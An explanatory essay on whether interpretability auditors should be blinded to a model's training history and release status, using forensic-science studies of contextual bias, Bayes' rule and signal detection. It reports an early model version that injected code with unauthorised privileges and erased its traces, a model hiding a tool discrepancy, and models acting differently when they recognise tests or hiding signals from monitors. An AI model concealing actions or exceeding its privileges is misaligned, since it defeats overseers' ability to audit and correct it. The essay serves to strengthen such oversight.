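# Blinding interpretability auditors to a model's training history

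## Interpretability audits and what an auditor may know beforehand

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings, alongside its behaviour, to find behaviour or aims that its developer did not want. Conversation alone can miss these, because testers see only the situations they think of and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a collection of deliberately flawed language models for comparing auditing tools, describes auditing more broadly as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviour.

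Auditors often know a good deal about a model before they examine its internals. During development, a model is saved at successive points in its training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Between two checkpoints the developer may apply an intervention, a training step meant to change a particular behaviour, such as retraining to remove deception that an earlier audit found. One checkpoint eventually becomes the release candidate, the version the developer intends to release. An auditor who knows this history may interpret an unclear internal signal differently from one who does not. Medical trials commonly guard against this kind of influence by blinding, which means withholding specified information from whoever makes a judgement. How much blinding could help in model audits depends on what auditors look at and how much of their verdict is interpretation.

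### What auditors look at

An auditor can study a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, or its activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model runs. Most tools in current audits work on activations. People can't interpret raw activations directly, and the tools differ in how they turn them into something a person can judge.

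A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. They found features for "ends with 91" active across the question itself, a sign that the model had worked out the answer before it ran the calculation tool the user had asked it to use.

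A linear probe is a direction in activation space that gives a score for one property. Researchers often build one by recording activations on prompts that have the property and on matched prompts that lack it, then subtracting the averages: w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it). A new activation h gets the score w · h. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports the model's safety testing, describes a probe for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model represents its situation as a test. Some of the prompts used to build it contained phrases such as "this is a test", and their counterparts described the same situations without those phrases.

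Other tools describe activations in words. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has a verbaliser, which turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor, which turns that text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², which favours texts that carry much of what the activation contains. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian and other languages, the texts referred to the language of the reply well before the model wrote any of it. The researchers later traced this behaviour to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

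A related tool, the activation oracle, answers an auditor's questions about an activation. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these oracles match or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless give more weight to unprompted descriptions. Asking whether the model thinks its user is a Russian speaker suggests an answer, and the oracle can produce a plausible one without using the activation. Outside suggestion can therefore bias the tools as well as the auditors who use them.

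### Why the same evidence allows several readings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of the difficulty. The study ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and examined the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the website Quora asked what a song means, those from Wikipedia described historical events and opened with a date, and those from novels showed characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a researcher with only one collection would have given the neuron a confident but wrong label.

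The study also measured how readily people see patterns. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets and 27 of the 33 random-direction sets, so an arbitrary direction looked as meaningful as a neuron. Both found one in only 4 of the 29 random draws, but at least one annotator did in 15. Annotators also varied widely, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. The model contributed to the illusion as well, since sentences of one kind cluster together in BERT's activations and each collection occupies its own region. These are small samples from an old model, and the rates do not carry over to modern tools, but the distinction between a real signal and a mistaken name for it still applies.

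Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. One example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. Earlier researchers had found that many methods drew nearly identical maps even after all of a network's parameters were reset, and that these maps resembled the output of a plain edge detector. Another example was single neurons with an appealing meaning, such as a "sentiment neuron" whose removal barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. They warned that visual inspection can act as a Rorschach test that reinforces the researcher's biases. They called for falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative measurements, baselines and experiments that intervene on the network. Their position paper does not measure bias in readers or discuss knowledge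 of a model's training, but such knowledge could influence an auditor through the bias it describes.

Later work has met part of their demand. Researchers now commonly test an interpretation by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations and watching the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found texts suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, converted both versions back into activations and steered with the difference. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. Researchers can also practise on models with known answers. AuditBench has 56 of these, covering 14 deliberately trained behaviours.

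Tools that describe activations in words have removed one interpretive step, but they can produce fluent sentences that are false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction checks only whether a text contains enough to rebuild the activation, and a text can pass that check with false claims in it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it won only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

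Researchers disagree about whether further training increases false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the rate substantial but roughly flat during training on Claude models, while Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased on the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final phase of training. When they kept the reward on longer, the texts became vague and hedged, so readers had to do more of the interpretation themselves.

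Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that claims about a model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text it was reading, which an auditor can easily compare with the text itself. An audit for deception needs claims about reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing tested such claims by giving a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and asking whether the verbal tool could show that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method made a difference. One explanation they offer is that activations hold little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

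Auditors settle such questions by weighing the context. In the arithmetic case above, the researchers had rigged the calculation tool to return 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbal descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Their reading is reasonable, but another auditor might have given the word "deception" more weight.

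The system card for Mythos Preview contains a more serious example. An early version found a way to inject code that ran with privileges it was not supposed to have, and wrote the code to erase its traces. According to a comment in the code, this kept later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic grants is technically plausible. However, features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, the verbaliser produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", and the model had called its approach "sneaky". Together, these make a strong case for a cover-up. The same kinds of evidence would settle very little if the model had only made a harmless deletion and the feature had been faint.

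### How much judgement each kind of evidence needs

The common forms of evidence leave very different amounts to the reader. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Evidence | Settled before anyone looks | Left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score against a threshold fixed in advance | Prompts, direction, cut-off | Whether the probe measures what its name implies |
| Share of descriptions that a grading model flags under a frozen rubric | Rubric, choice of tokens | Borderline cases, and what the share means |
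| Change in behaviour after steering | Vector, strength, outcome to count | Whether the effect supports the hypothesis or is a side effect |
| A labelled feature active at a given moment | The feature and its label | Whether the label fits this text |
| Free-text account of what a feature or description means in this case | Almost nothing | Which phrases count, which theme they form, which innocent explanations to drop |

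A measure can be poor even if reading it takes little judgement. Anthropic found its evaluation-awareness probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with judgements from the verbal tool. Rubrics also depend on their designers' choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the grader flagged at least one of 50 sampled descriptions, a rule they call arbitrary. The grader did agree with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. In the Mythos Preview audit, 9.4 per cent of the model's turns were too ambiguous to classify.

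At the bottom of the table, even explicit evidence can mislead. One AuditBench model grows steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigators summaries that described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Background knowledge can influence an audit most in these lower rows. It can also influence the result at the top if someone sets the threshold after seeing the release candidate's score.

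### Two kinds of prior knowledge

An auditor may know which interventions a checkpoint received and whether it is the release candidate. Developers may well supply both facts in the same briefing, but the facts affect an audit differently.

A training intervention changes what a model is likely to contain. Retraining against deception, for example, should make deception rarer, and knowing about the retraining also affects where an auditor searches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar effect when automated auditors had to find the source of a flaw planted in a model. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents appeared to have a strong prior that flaws come from later training, and when they had the later data they mostly searched it, although the documents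 responsible were in the pretraining data.

Release status mainly affects the consequences of a mistake. A false positive, a report of a problem the model does not have, delays a launch, while a miss exposes users to the problem. These consequences affect the decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence must look before the auditor reports a finding. Release status also gives some indirect information about the model, because developers tend to pick a checkpoint that did well in earlier tests. Anthropic reports in its system card that the cover-up transcripts came from earlier versions of Mythos Preview and that it had not observed the behaviour in the final one. Its staff therefore knew which version was which by the time they wrote the card, but this does not show whether that knowledge influenced any of their interpretations.

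An invented case puts the two together. A developer gives an auditor two checkpoints, A and B. In the same test, each completes a coding task, deletes a log file it had created along the way, and omits the deletion from its closing summary. In each, a feature with the label "concealment" is weakly active at the moment of deletion, at the same level. The developer tells the auditor that B has gone through retraining to remove deception and is due for release next week. A has had no such retraining, and nobody plans to release it. The auditor could read the signal in several ways:

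- The label does not fit. The feature responds to deleting files in general, and neither model is hiding anything.
- The activation is noise, at a level that would turn up in plenty of harmless transcripts.
- Both models conceal a small thing, and B's retraining did not work.
- A conceals, while B retains the concept without acting on it. The signal in B is a residue.
- Retraining taught B to conceal more skilfully, so the faint signal understates the problem.
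- The feature means something different in B, because retraining shifted the activations on which researchers had fitted the sparse autoencoder.

Without knowing a model's history, an auditor can attribute the signal in either checkpoint to a bad label, noise or real concealment. An auditor who knows about the retraining can also suspect that the signal is left over from before it, that the model has learned to hide better, or that the feature's meaning has shifted. Some of these explanations are reassuring and others alarming, so from the same number a trusting auditor can conclude that the signal is left over and a suspicious one that the model is hiding better. Knowing the release date adds no new explanation, but it gives the auditor a reason to prefer one, perhaps the harmless one because a launch is waiting, or the alarming one because users will soon be exposed. The auditor can test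 some of the explanations by checking whether the feature is active in a hundred routine deletions, or by suppressing it and seeing whether the summary changes. Knowing the history can influence which of these tests the auditor runs.

### Whom to blind

Blinding the auditor is different from blinding the model, which means keeping it from recognising a test and has its own literature. According to Anthropic, verbal descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary use. When its researchers suppressed the internal representations of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Blinding the auditor to a checkpoint's history does not protect against a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test.

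A developer could also blind the training team by not telling it which features and probes the auditors watch. Otherwise the team might, perhaps unintentionally, keep adjusting a model until those signals weaken. If B's trainers had worked to suppress the "concealment" feature, its weakness in B would be little evidence about concealment, and hiding B's history from the auditor would make that problem harder to notice.

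A literature search found no experiment that gave human interpretability auditors the same evidence and varied only what they knew about the model. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) called for research on what it termed implicit human cognitive bias. *HIVE* (2021) later found that people who saw explanations of an image classifier's predictions tended to believe the predictions whether or not they were right, but it did not vary what people knew about the classifier.

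The BERT study comes closer, because its annotators knew which text collection each set of sentences came from but not whether the set held top-activating sentences or a random draw. It had no comparison group that was told which kind of set it had, so it cannot show what the blinding changed. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) applies blinding to a language model that analyses data, to measure how much of the model's output comes from the data supplied and how much from its training. It does not claim that the blinded results are more correct.

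## When prior knowledge improves a judgement and when it distorts it

An auditor who knows that a developer has retrained a checkpoint against deception has good reason to think deception less likely in it. Whether that belief should also influence how the auditor reads a faint "concealment" signal is a separate question. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, keeps the belief and the signal apart. In its odds form it is:

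P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

H is the claim that the model has the problem, and E is what the auditor observed. The prior odds, P(H) / P(not H), reflect everything known before the audit, including the training history. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), measures how much more probable the observation is if the model has the problem than if it does not. An observation with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

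The auditor's verdict can itself serve as the evidence. Suppose one checkpoint in ten has a certain problem, and an auditor catches 80 per cent of real problems but raises a false alarm on 20 per cent of sound models. The prior odds of a problem are 1 to 9. Flawed models get a clean report 20 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent, so a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a chance of 2.7 per cent. A report of a problem has a ratio of 4 and raises the chance to 31 per cent.

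Signal detection theory, the psychology of decisions about uncertain signals, attributes an auditor's error rates to discrimination and the decision threshold. Discrimination is how well the auditor can tell flawed models from sound ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the auditor needs before calling a model flawed. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) illustrates the difference with a vibrating phone. Two people may have an equally good sense of touch but different thresholds. Someone expecting an important call reacts to the faintest buzz, and so catches the call but also has many false alarms. Someone who hates interruptions waits for a definite buzz and misses some calls.

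In the simplest version, each model gives the auditor an impression of a certain strength. Impressions from sound models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those from flawed models the same distribution moved up by a distance d′. The auditor reports a problem when the impression exceeds a threshold c:

share of problems caught = Φ(d′ − c)
share of false positives = Φ(−c)

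Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The auditor in the example has d′ = 1.68 and c = 0.84. Raising c lowers both rates, while a better auditor or tool increases d′. Albright points out that a person who receives a single verdict can't tell whether it came from good discrimination and a strict threshold or from poor discrimination and a loose one.

### Why context might make auditors more accurate

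Most of the argument about outside information has taken place in forensic science, where examiners decide whether two fingerprints, bullets or shoe marks have the same source. A serious case for telling examiners about the rest of the investigation rests on what philosophers call the principle of total evidence, which holds that an inference should use all the relevant information available. *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of a judge who disregards relevant facts about a defendant, which everybody would think wrong.

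In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues argue that information that inclines an examiner towards a match may produce more correct answers, because real casework contains more matching than non-matching samples. In *Reply*, their response to a critic, they add that ignoring prior probabilities is itself a well-known error, base-rate neglect. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) makes a similar point from statistics, where researchers often choose a biased estimator because its estimates tend to fall closer to the true value.

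If retraining usually works, an auditor who gives retrained checkpoints the benefit of the doubt will be right more often than one who treats all checkpoints alike. Bayes' rule supports using training history this way to form a belief about the checkpoint.

Prior knowledge can make an auditor's judgement more accurate without making the report more useful. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect. The examiner then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. The confession makes this answer more likely to be true, but the jury also hears about the confession and treats the match as independent evidence, even though it rests partly on the confession. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, in which examiners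 who make their own answers more accurate can make a wrong verdict more likely.

A real example is Josiah Sutton, a young Texan convicted of rape on the victim's identification and a DNA analyst's report. The analyst knew of the identification before running the test, and the victim knew of the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing excluded him.

Accuracy is a poor measure of what an expert contributes. In the audit example, the auditor who catches 80 per cent of problems and wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean checkpoints gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of checkpoints. Someone who declares every checkpoint clean without examining any is right on 90 per cent, but those reports have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they provide no evidence about which checkpoints have problems. Sikorski and Gebharter quote the psychologist Jeff Kukucka making the same point about a novice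 who achieves respectable accuracy at matching fingerprints by copying the DNA laboratory's conclusions.

Sikorski and Gebharter conclude that the principle of total evidence needs a limit. When a person follows a defined procedure and someone else draws inferences from the result, the procedure should use all the evidence it can properly take as input and nothing more. A judge has no such fixed procedure and should consider all the evidence. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the harm to verdicts, and that doing so may be impossible.

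### What a shifting threshold does to fingerprint evidence

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, quantified the argument by fitting a signal-detection model to the results of a large study of fingerprint examiners, who could report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. In the model, perceived similarity has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for prints from different sources, and mean 3.52 and standard deviation 1.54 for prints from the same source. The examiners' results implied that they identified a print when similarity exceeded 2.97 and excluded it when similarity was below 1.21.

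At that threshold, an identification has a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, to 2.75, cuts the ratio to around 250, and lowering it to 2.0 cuts it to 38.7. (Recalculating from the published parameters gives about 430, 230 and 37, so the figures are approximate, but the pattern is the same.) The ratio falls because true identifications are already common at a high threshold and cannot increase much, while false ones are extremely rare and multiply quickly as the threshold drops. Any downward shift therefore makes an identification weaker evidence, whether or not the examiner notices the shift.

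Thompson then modelled a simple legal system that uses the examiner's findings. An eyewitness identifies 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. If the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect, the court convicts. If the witness identifies the suspect and the examiner's finding is inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. In every other case it acquits.

| Thresholds for identification / exclusion | Innocent suspects convicted | Guilty suspects convicted | Guilty rate ÷ innocent rate |
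|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 / 1.75 | 0.61% | 53.2% | 87 |
| 3.00 / 1.25 | 1.61% | 62.4% | 39 |
| 2.50 / 0.75 | 3.48% | 69.6% | 20 |
| 2.00 / 0.25 | 6.30% | 74.4% | 11 |
| 1.75 / 0.00 | 8.10% | 76.4% | 9 |

The examiners in the original study used thresholds close to 3.00 and 1.25. If incriminating information led them to lower both thresholds by one standard deviation, the court would convict 12 more of every 100 guilty suspects, and an innocent suspect's risk of conviction would almost quadruple.

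Lower thresholds can be better on a utilitarian count. Thompson scored each correct verdict +1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. When only 10 per cent of suspects are guilty, the strictest thresholds score best, at 85, and the loosest score 15. When 90 per cent are guilty, the loosest score best, at 49 against 15, because they produce far fewer false acquittals. This is the strongest form of the argument for using context. But at the loosest thresholds each innocent suspect faces the same 8.1 per cent risk of false conviction, whatever the share of suspects who are guilty. Thompson also doubts that examiners could achieve this gain, since they depend on police and prosecutors for their view of the case, which may be incomplete or slanted.

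The size of the effect on innocent suspects depends heavily on the assumption that the model's imaginary court convicts on half of inconclusive results when the witness is positive. At the lowest thresholds, the examiner wrongly identifies about 4 per cent of innocent suspects and returns an inconclusive result for another 46 per cent. Those inconclusive results account for nearly 7 of the 8.1 percentage points. A court that never convicted on an inconclusive result would make far fewer mistakes, though the number would still rise as the thresholds fell. Thompson offers the model to illustrate a principle, not to estimate real error rates, and he grants that little is known about how examiners set thresholds in casework. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, write that the analysis proves that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk to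 the innocent. The proof holds within the model, but whether outside information moves thresholds in practice would have to be tested in experiments on examiners.

### The same calculation for an audit

In an audit before release, the report that matters most is often one that finds no problems, so the main worry is a rise in the auditor's threshold for reporting one. Suppose the auditor from the earlier example learns that the developer has retrained the model, and now demands stronger evidence before reporting a problem. The auditor catches 50 per cent of problems, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. In signal-detection terms, the threshold has risen from 0.84 to 1.64, but the auditor can still detect problems about as well as before (d′ is 1.64, against 1.68).

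If the prior chance is still 10 per cent, a clean report now leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of a problem, twice the earlier figure. Out of 1,000 such checkpoints, 100 have the problem, and the auditor misses 50 of them instead of 20. A manager who knows the auditor's usual error rates but hasn't heard about the shift still puts the chance of a problem after a clean report at 2.7 per cent. A report of a problem has become stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 4, and the auditor is right on 90.5 per cent of checkpoints instead of 80. As in Thompson's paradox, an auditor looking back on a record of correct verdicts would see an improvement, even though the clean reports on which the manager relies have become less reliable.

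So far the example has left the effect of the retraining out of the prior. If the retraining lowers the chance of a problem from 10 per cent to 5, the chance that remains after a clean report from the stricter auditor is 2.7 per cent. A manager who combines the new prior with the old error rates gets 1.3 per cent. This figure is too low because the retraining has affected it twice, through the manager's prior and through the auditor's threshold.

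| Prior chance of a problem | Problems caught / false positives | Chance after a clean report | Who arrives at this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% / 20% | 2.7% | Correct for an auditor who keeps the usual threshold |
| 10% | 50% / 5% | 5.5% | Correct after the shift, if retraining changed nothing |
| 5% | 50% / 5% | 2.7% | Correct after the shift, if retraining halved the prior |
| 5% | 80% / 20% | 1.3% | A manager who counts the retraining and doesn't know of the shift |

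These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not come from a real audit. The figure of 2.7 per cent appears twice by coincidence. A manager who knew about neither the retraining nor the shift would make two mistakes that happened to cancel out.

The 1.3 per cent in the last row would be correct if the auditor had not known about the retraining and had kept the usual threshold. Blinding makes the manager's simple calculation valid and leaves fewer problems undetected. But it also produces more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. If 50 of 1,000 retrained checkpoints have the problem, an auditor with the usual threshold raises 190 false alarms, and an auditor with the stricter threshold raises about 48.

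A developer could instead measure the auditor's error rates under real audit conditions, with the training history in view. The manager would then apply those rates, 50 and 5 per cent, and get the right answer without blinding. Forensic laboratories face the same choice, and Thompson supports proposals to slip samples with known answers into their routine work so that examiners don't know when they are being tested. Error rates measured when investigators knew nothing of a model's training may not apply to audits when they know its history.

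Asking auditors to disclose any shift is easier, but they may not be aware of one. Thompson's earlier article describes a study in which shoppers tended to prefer the pair of socks furthest to the right but credited its quality. He warns that replacing verdicts with statements of evidential strength removes the threshold but not necessarily the bias, because outside information could also influence an examiner's estimate of the likelihood ratio. The distortion can grow when several people work in sequence. Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, found in simulations that minor biases early in a forensic analysis could lead to large ones in the final judgement of guilt.

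Curley and colleagues also argue that context provides a sanity check. A result that looks implausible given the rest of the case may prompt the examiner to look again and discover a contaminated sample. Likewise, an auditor who finds strong signs of deception in a model just retrained against it might recheck the tools and catch a real mistake. But a clean result on the same model surprises nobody, so the auditor would recheck only the signs of deception. Suppose the original auditor, with the usual threshold, takes an independent second look at every apparent problem and reports only those that show up twice. The share of problems caught falls to 64 per cent and the false positive rate to 4 per cent. With a 10 per cent prior, the chance of a problem after a clean report rises from 2.7 to 4 per cent. Rechecking a fixed sample of results, including clean ones, would keep most of the benefit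 without requiring the auditor to know the model's history.

### Release status and the cost of a finding

According to Reason's *Rational Bias in Forensics*, a magazine summary of work by Glen Whitman and Roger Koppl, examiners' conclusions depend on two subjective factors besides the test results: their prior beliefs about guilt, and how much they care about convicting the guilty relative to the innocent. Both appear in the standard rule for acting on evidence. If only mistakes carry a cost, a person should report a problem when

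likelihood ratio > [P(not H) / P(H)] × [cost of a false positive / cost of a miss]

Knowing about an intervention changes the prior odds of a problem, while knowing a model's release status mostly changes how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. With a 10 per cent prior and equally bad errors, an auditor should report a problem only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9. If a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, because users are about to get the model, any ratio above 1 is enough.

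The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* holds that examiners should rely solely on task-relevant information. In Thompson's formal version, a fact C is relevant if it changes the probability of the evidence E under either hypothesis, so that P(E | H, C) differs from P(E | H) or P(E | not H, C) differs from P(E | not H). The surface a fingerprint came from is relevant because a curved surface distorts a print no matter who left it. A confession is not relevant, and release status generally isn't either, since a launch date doesn't change a model's weights or the activations it has when it conceals its actions.

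Someone still has to weigh how serious each kind of error would be. Thompson argues that no threshold is neutral, because each one trades one kind of error against another, and that examiners should therefore set thresholds together with legal professionals. For an audit, this suggests that the people responsible for the launch should agree on the seriousness of each error, and on one threshold for all checkpoints, before anyone looks at the results. They can still hold back a release candidate on evidence that would not matter in a research model. If the auditor makes that adjustment privately, nobody else can tell whether the auditor raised or lowered the threshold.

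A developer should probably spend more effort auditing a version that millions of people will use, which complicates the claim that auditors don't need to know the release status. More effort improves discrimination, and managers can assign the hours without explaining why. But an auditor who gets three weeks for one checkpoint and two days for each of the others will guess which one is due for release, so the blinding holds only if the developer gives several checkpoints three weeks.

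Auditors also need to know how people will use a model. Thompson's earlier article cites cases in which forensic laboratories ran useless or even harmful tests because analysts had misunderstood the facts. An auditor who doesn't know that a model will control a company's file system might never examine what happens when it deletes logs. A developer can tell auditors what access the model will have, for every checkpoint under audit, without revealing which one it intends to ship.

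Knowing that a checkpoint was released can improve an auditor's judgement if the developer chose it for its low score. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that are equally prone to concealment, measures each with a noisy probe, and releases the one with the lowest score. On average, that score is about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise below the true level, because it is partly luck. The auditor can avoid this error without knowing about the selection by running the probe again on new prompts. But if the auditor has only the old score, blinding would mislead them, because they need to know how the developer chose the checkpoint.

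### Intervention history and the description of a feature

Intervention history is much more relevant, because retraining does change what a model is likely to contain. Whether the auditor should see it depends on the question the auditor is answering. Whoever decides whether the model conceals its actions should use the training history along with all the other evidence. But a description of what a feature is active on, and what changes when we suppress it, does not depend on that history. If the "concealment" feature is active in 90 of 100 routine file deletions, including those the model openly reports, that is true whatever the developer was trying to achieve.

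The two checkpoints that delete a log file show what goes wrong when the questions merge. An auditor who doesn't know the history might write that the feature is weakly active at the moment of deletion and that suppressing it leaves the closing summary unchanged. One who knows about the retraining might write that the model retains a residue of its former concealment. The word "residue" already reflects the retraining, so a manager who then lowers the estimate because of the retraining counts it twice.

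Training history is sometimes relevant to what a feature does, because retraining can shift the activations so that an older label no longer fits. In that case, the auditor needs to know only that the dictionary comes from a different checkpoint, not that the retraining targeted deception. If labels were routinely rechecked on every checkpoint, the auditor would not need to know even that.

Training that acts on the signal itself is a more serious exception. Suppose a concealing model normally shows a strong signal 80 per cent of the time and an honest one 10 per cent. A weak signal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and lowers a 10 per cent prior probability of concealment to 2.4 per cent. If the developer has trained the model in a way that suppresses the feature, a concealing model might show a strong signal only 15 per cent of the time and an honest one 5 per cent. The ratio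 for a weak signal becomes 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, and the chance of concealment falls only to 9 per cent. The training history is task-relevant by the Commission's definition, since it changes the probability of the evidence under both hypotheses. The auditor can describe the signal as weak without knowing the history, but whoever interprets it must know, or they would be falsely reassured by a nearly uninformative result.

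The boundary is least certain for free-text evidence, where an auditor decides which phrases in a verbal description of an activation matter. Quoting "cleanup to avoid detection" as a finding is already a step towards a conclusion. In forensic science, Thompson (2020), in *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, maintained that the Commission's definition draws a bright line between helpful and unhelpful context. Curley and colleagues disagreed in *Reply*, citing a survey in which between a fifth and a third of forensic analysts would review a suspect's confession. The survey shows that some practitioners disagree with the rule, not that the rule is vague, and a confession is one of its easy cases. Their better objection is that the definition relies on probabilities that examiners often can't calculate. Auditors have the same problem. Nobody can say exactly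 how probable the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" would be in an innocent model that had just tidied up its files, so an auditor has to estimate it, and knowing the model's history can influence the estimate without the auditor noticing.

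## Experiments on forensic examiners given case information

Psychologists have tested for about twenty years whether outside information changes how trained people interpret unclear evidence. They usually give examiners the same evidence with different background stories and compare the answers. Examiners also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, even without a background story. Without a comparison group that gets no story, researchers can't tell bias from ordinary inconsistency.

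### Fingerprints and DNA

The early tests used fingerprint examiners, who compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave each of five experts a pair of prints that the expert had earlier judged to match, and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, only one still reported a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. All five heard the same story, so the study doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without it.

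The psychologist Itiel Dror and Charlton then made such a comparison. They sent six experts prints from real cases that the same experts had judged in the past, half as matches and half as exclusions, and presented them as new cases. Some came with case information, such as a confession or an alibi, and some came without. Over 48 trials the experts changed six of their earlier decisions, and only two experts were consistent throughout. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gives the best-known form of the result, that examiners changed 17 per cent of their own judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi.

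Six changes in 48 trials is 12.5 per cent, so the 17 per cent must refer only to the prints that came with case information. Four changes in 24 trials would give that figure, leaving two among the 24 prints without case information. If so, the rate of change was twice as high with case information, but a difference of two decisions among six people could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment, described by Stewart and Kukucka, involved software that searches a fingerprint database and lists the most similar prints. The researchers shuffled the lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

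Analysts must use judgment to decide which traces belong to whom in a mixture of several people's DNA, despite DNA analysis's reputation for objectivity. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used evidence from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and testified against other men, who denied involvement. State law required corroboration for his testimony to be admitted, and the DNA analysts in the case provided it by concluding that they could not exclude the men he named. The researchers sent the same charts and technical details, without the case information, to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, who had almost nine years' experience on average. Twelve excluded one of the suspects, four called the evidence on him inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion.

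The researchers did not assign analysts at random to hear about the plea bargain, so it may not explain the original judgement. Two analysts made that judgement, according to the student magazine BlueSci (2012). They were working on a live case, and perhaps under another laboratory's rules, so they differed from the other 17 in more than what they knew. Dror and Hampikian cite unpublished work in which volunteer laboratories analysed one identical mixture and calculated statistics ranging from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion. Since results varied that much without any case information, the original analysts might have reached the same conclusion without knowing of the plea bargain. The more secure finding is that 17 colleagues who followed the same guidelines gave three different answers, so the evidence was ambiguous enough for case information to influence them. Dror and Hampikian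 write that one cannot estimate the size of the effect without more studies.

### The 2019 review

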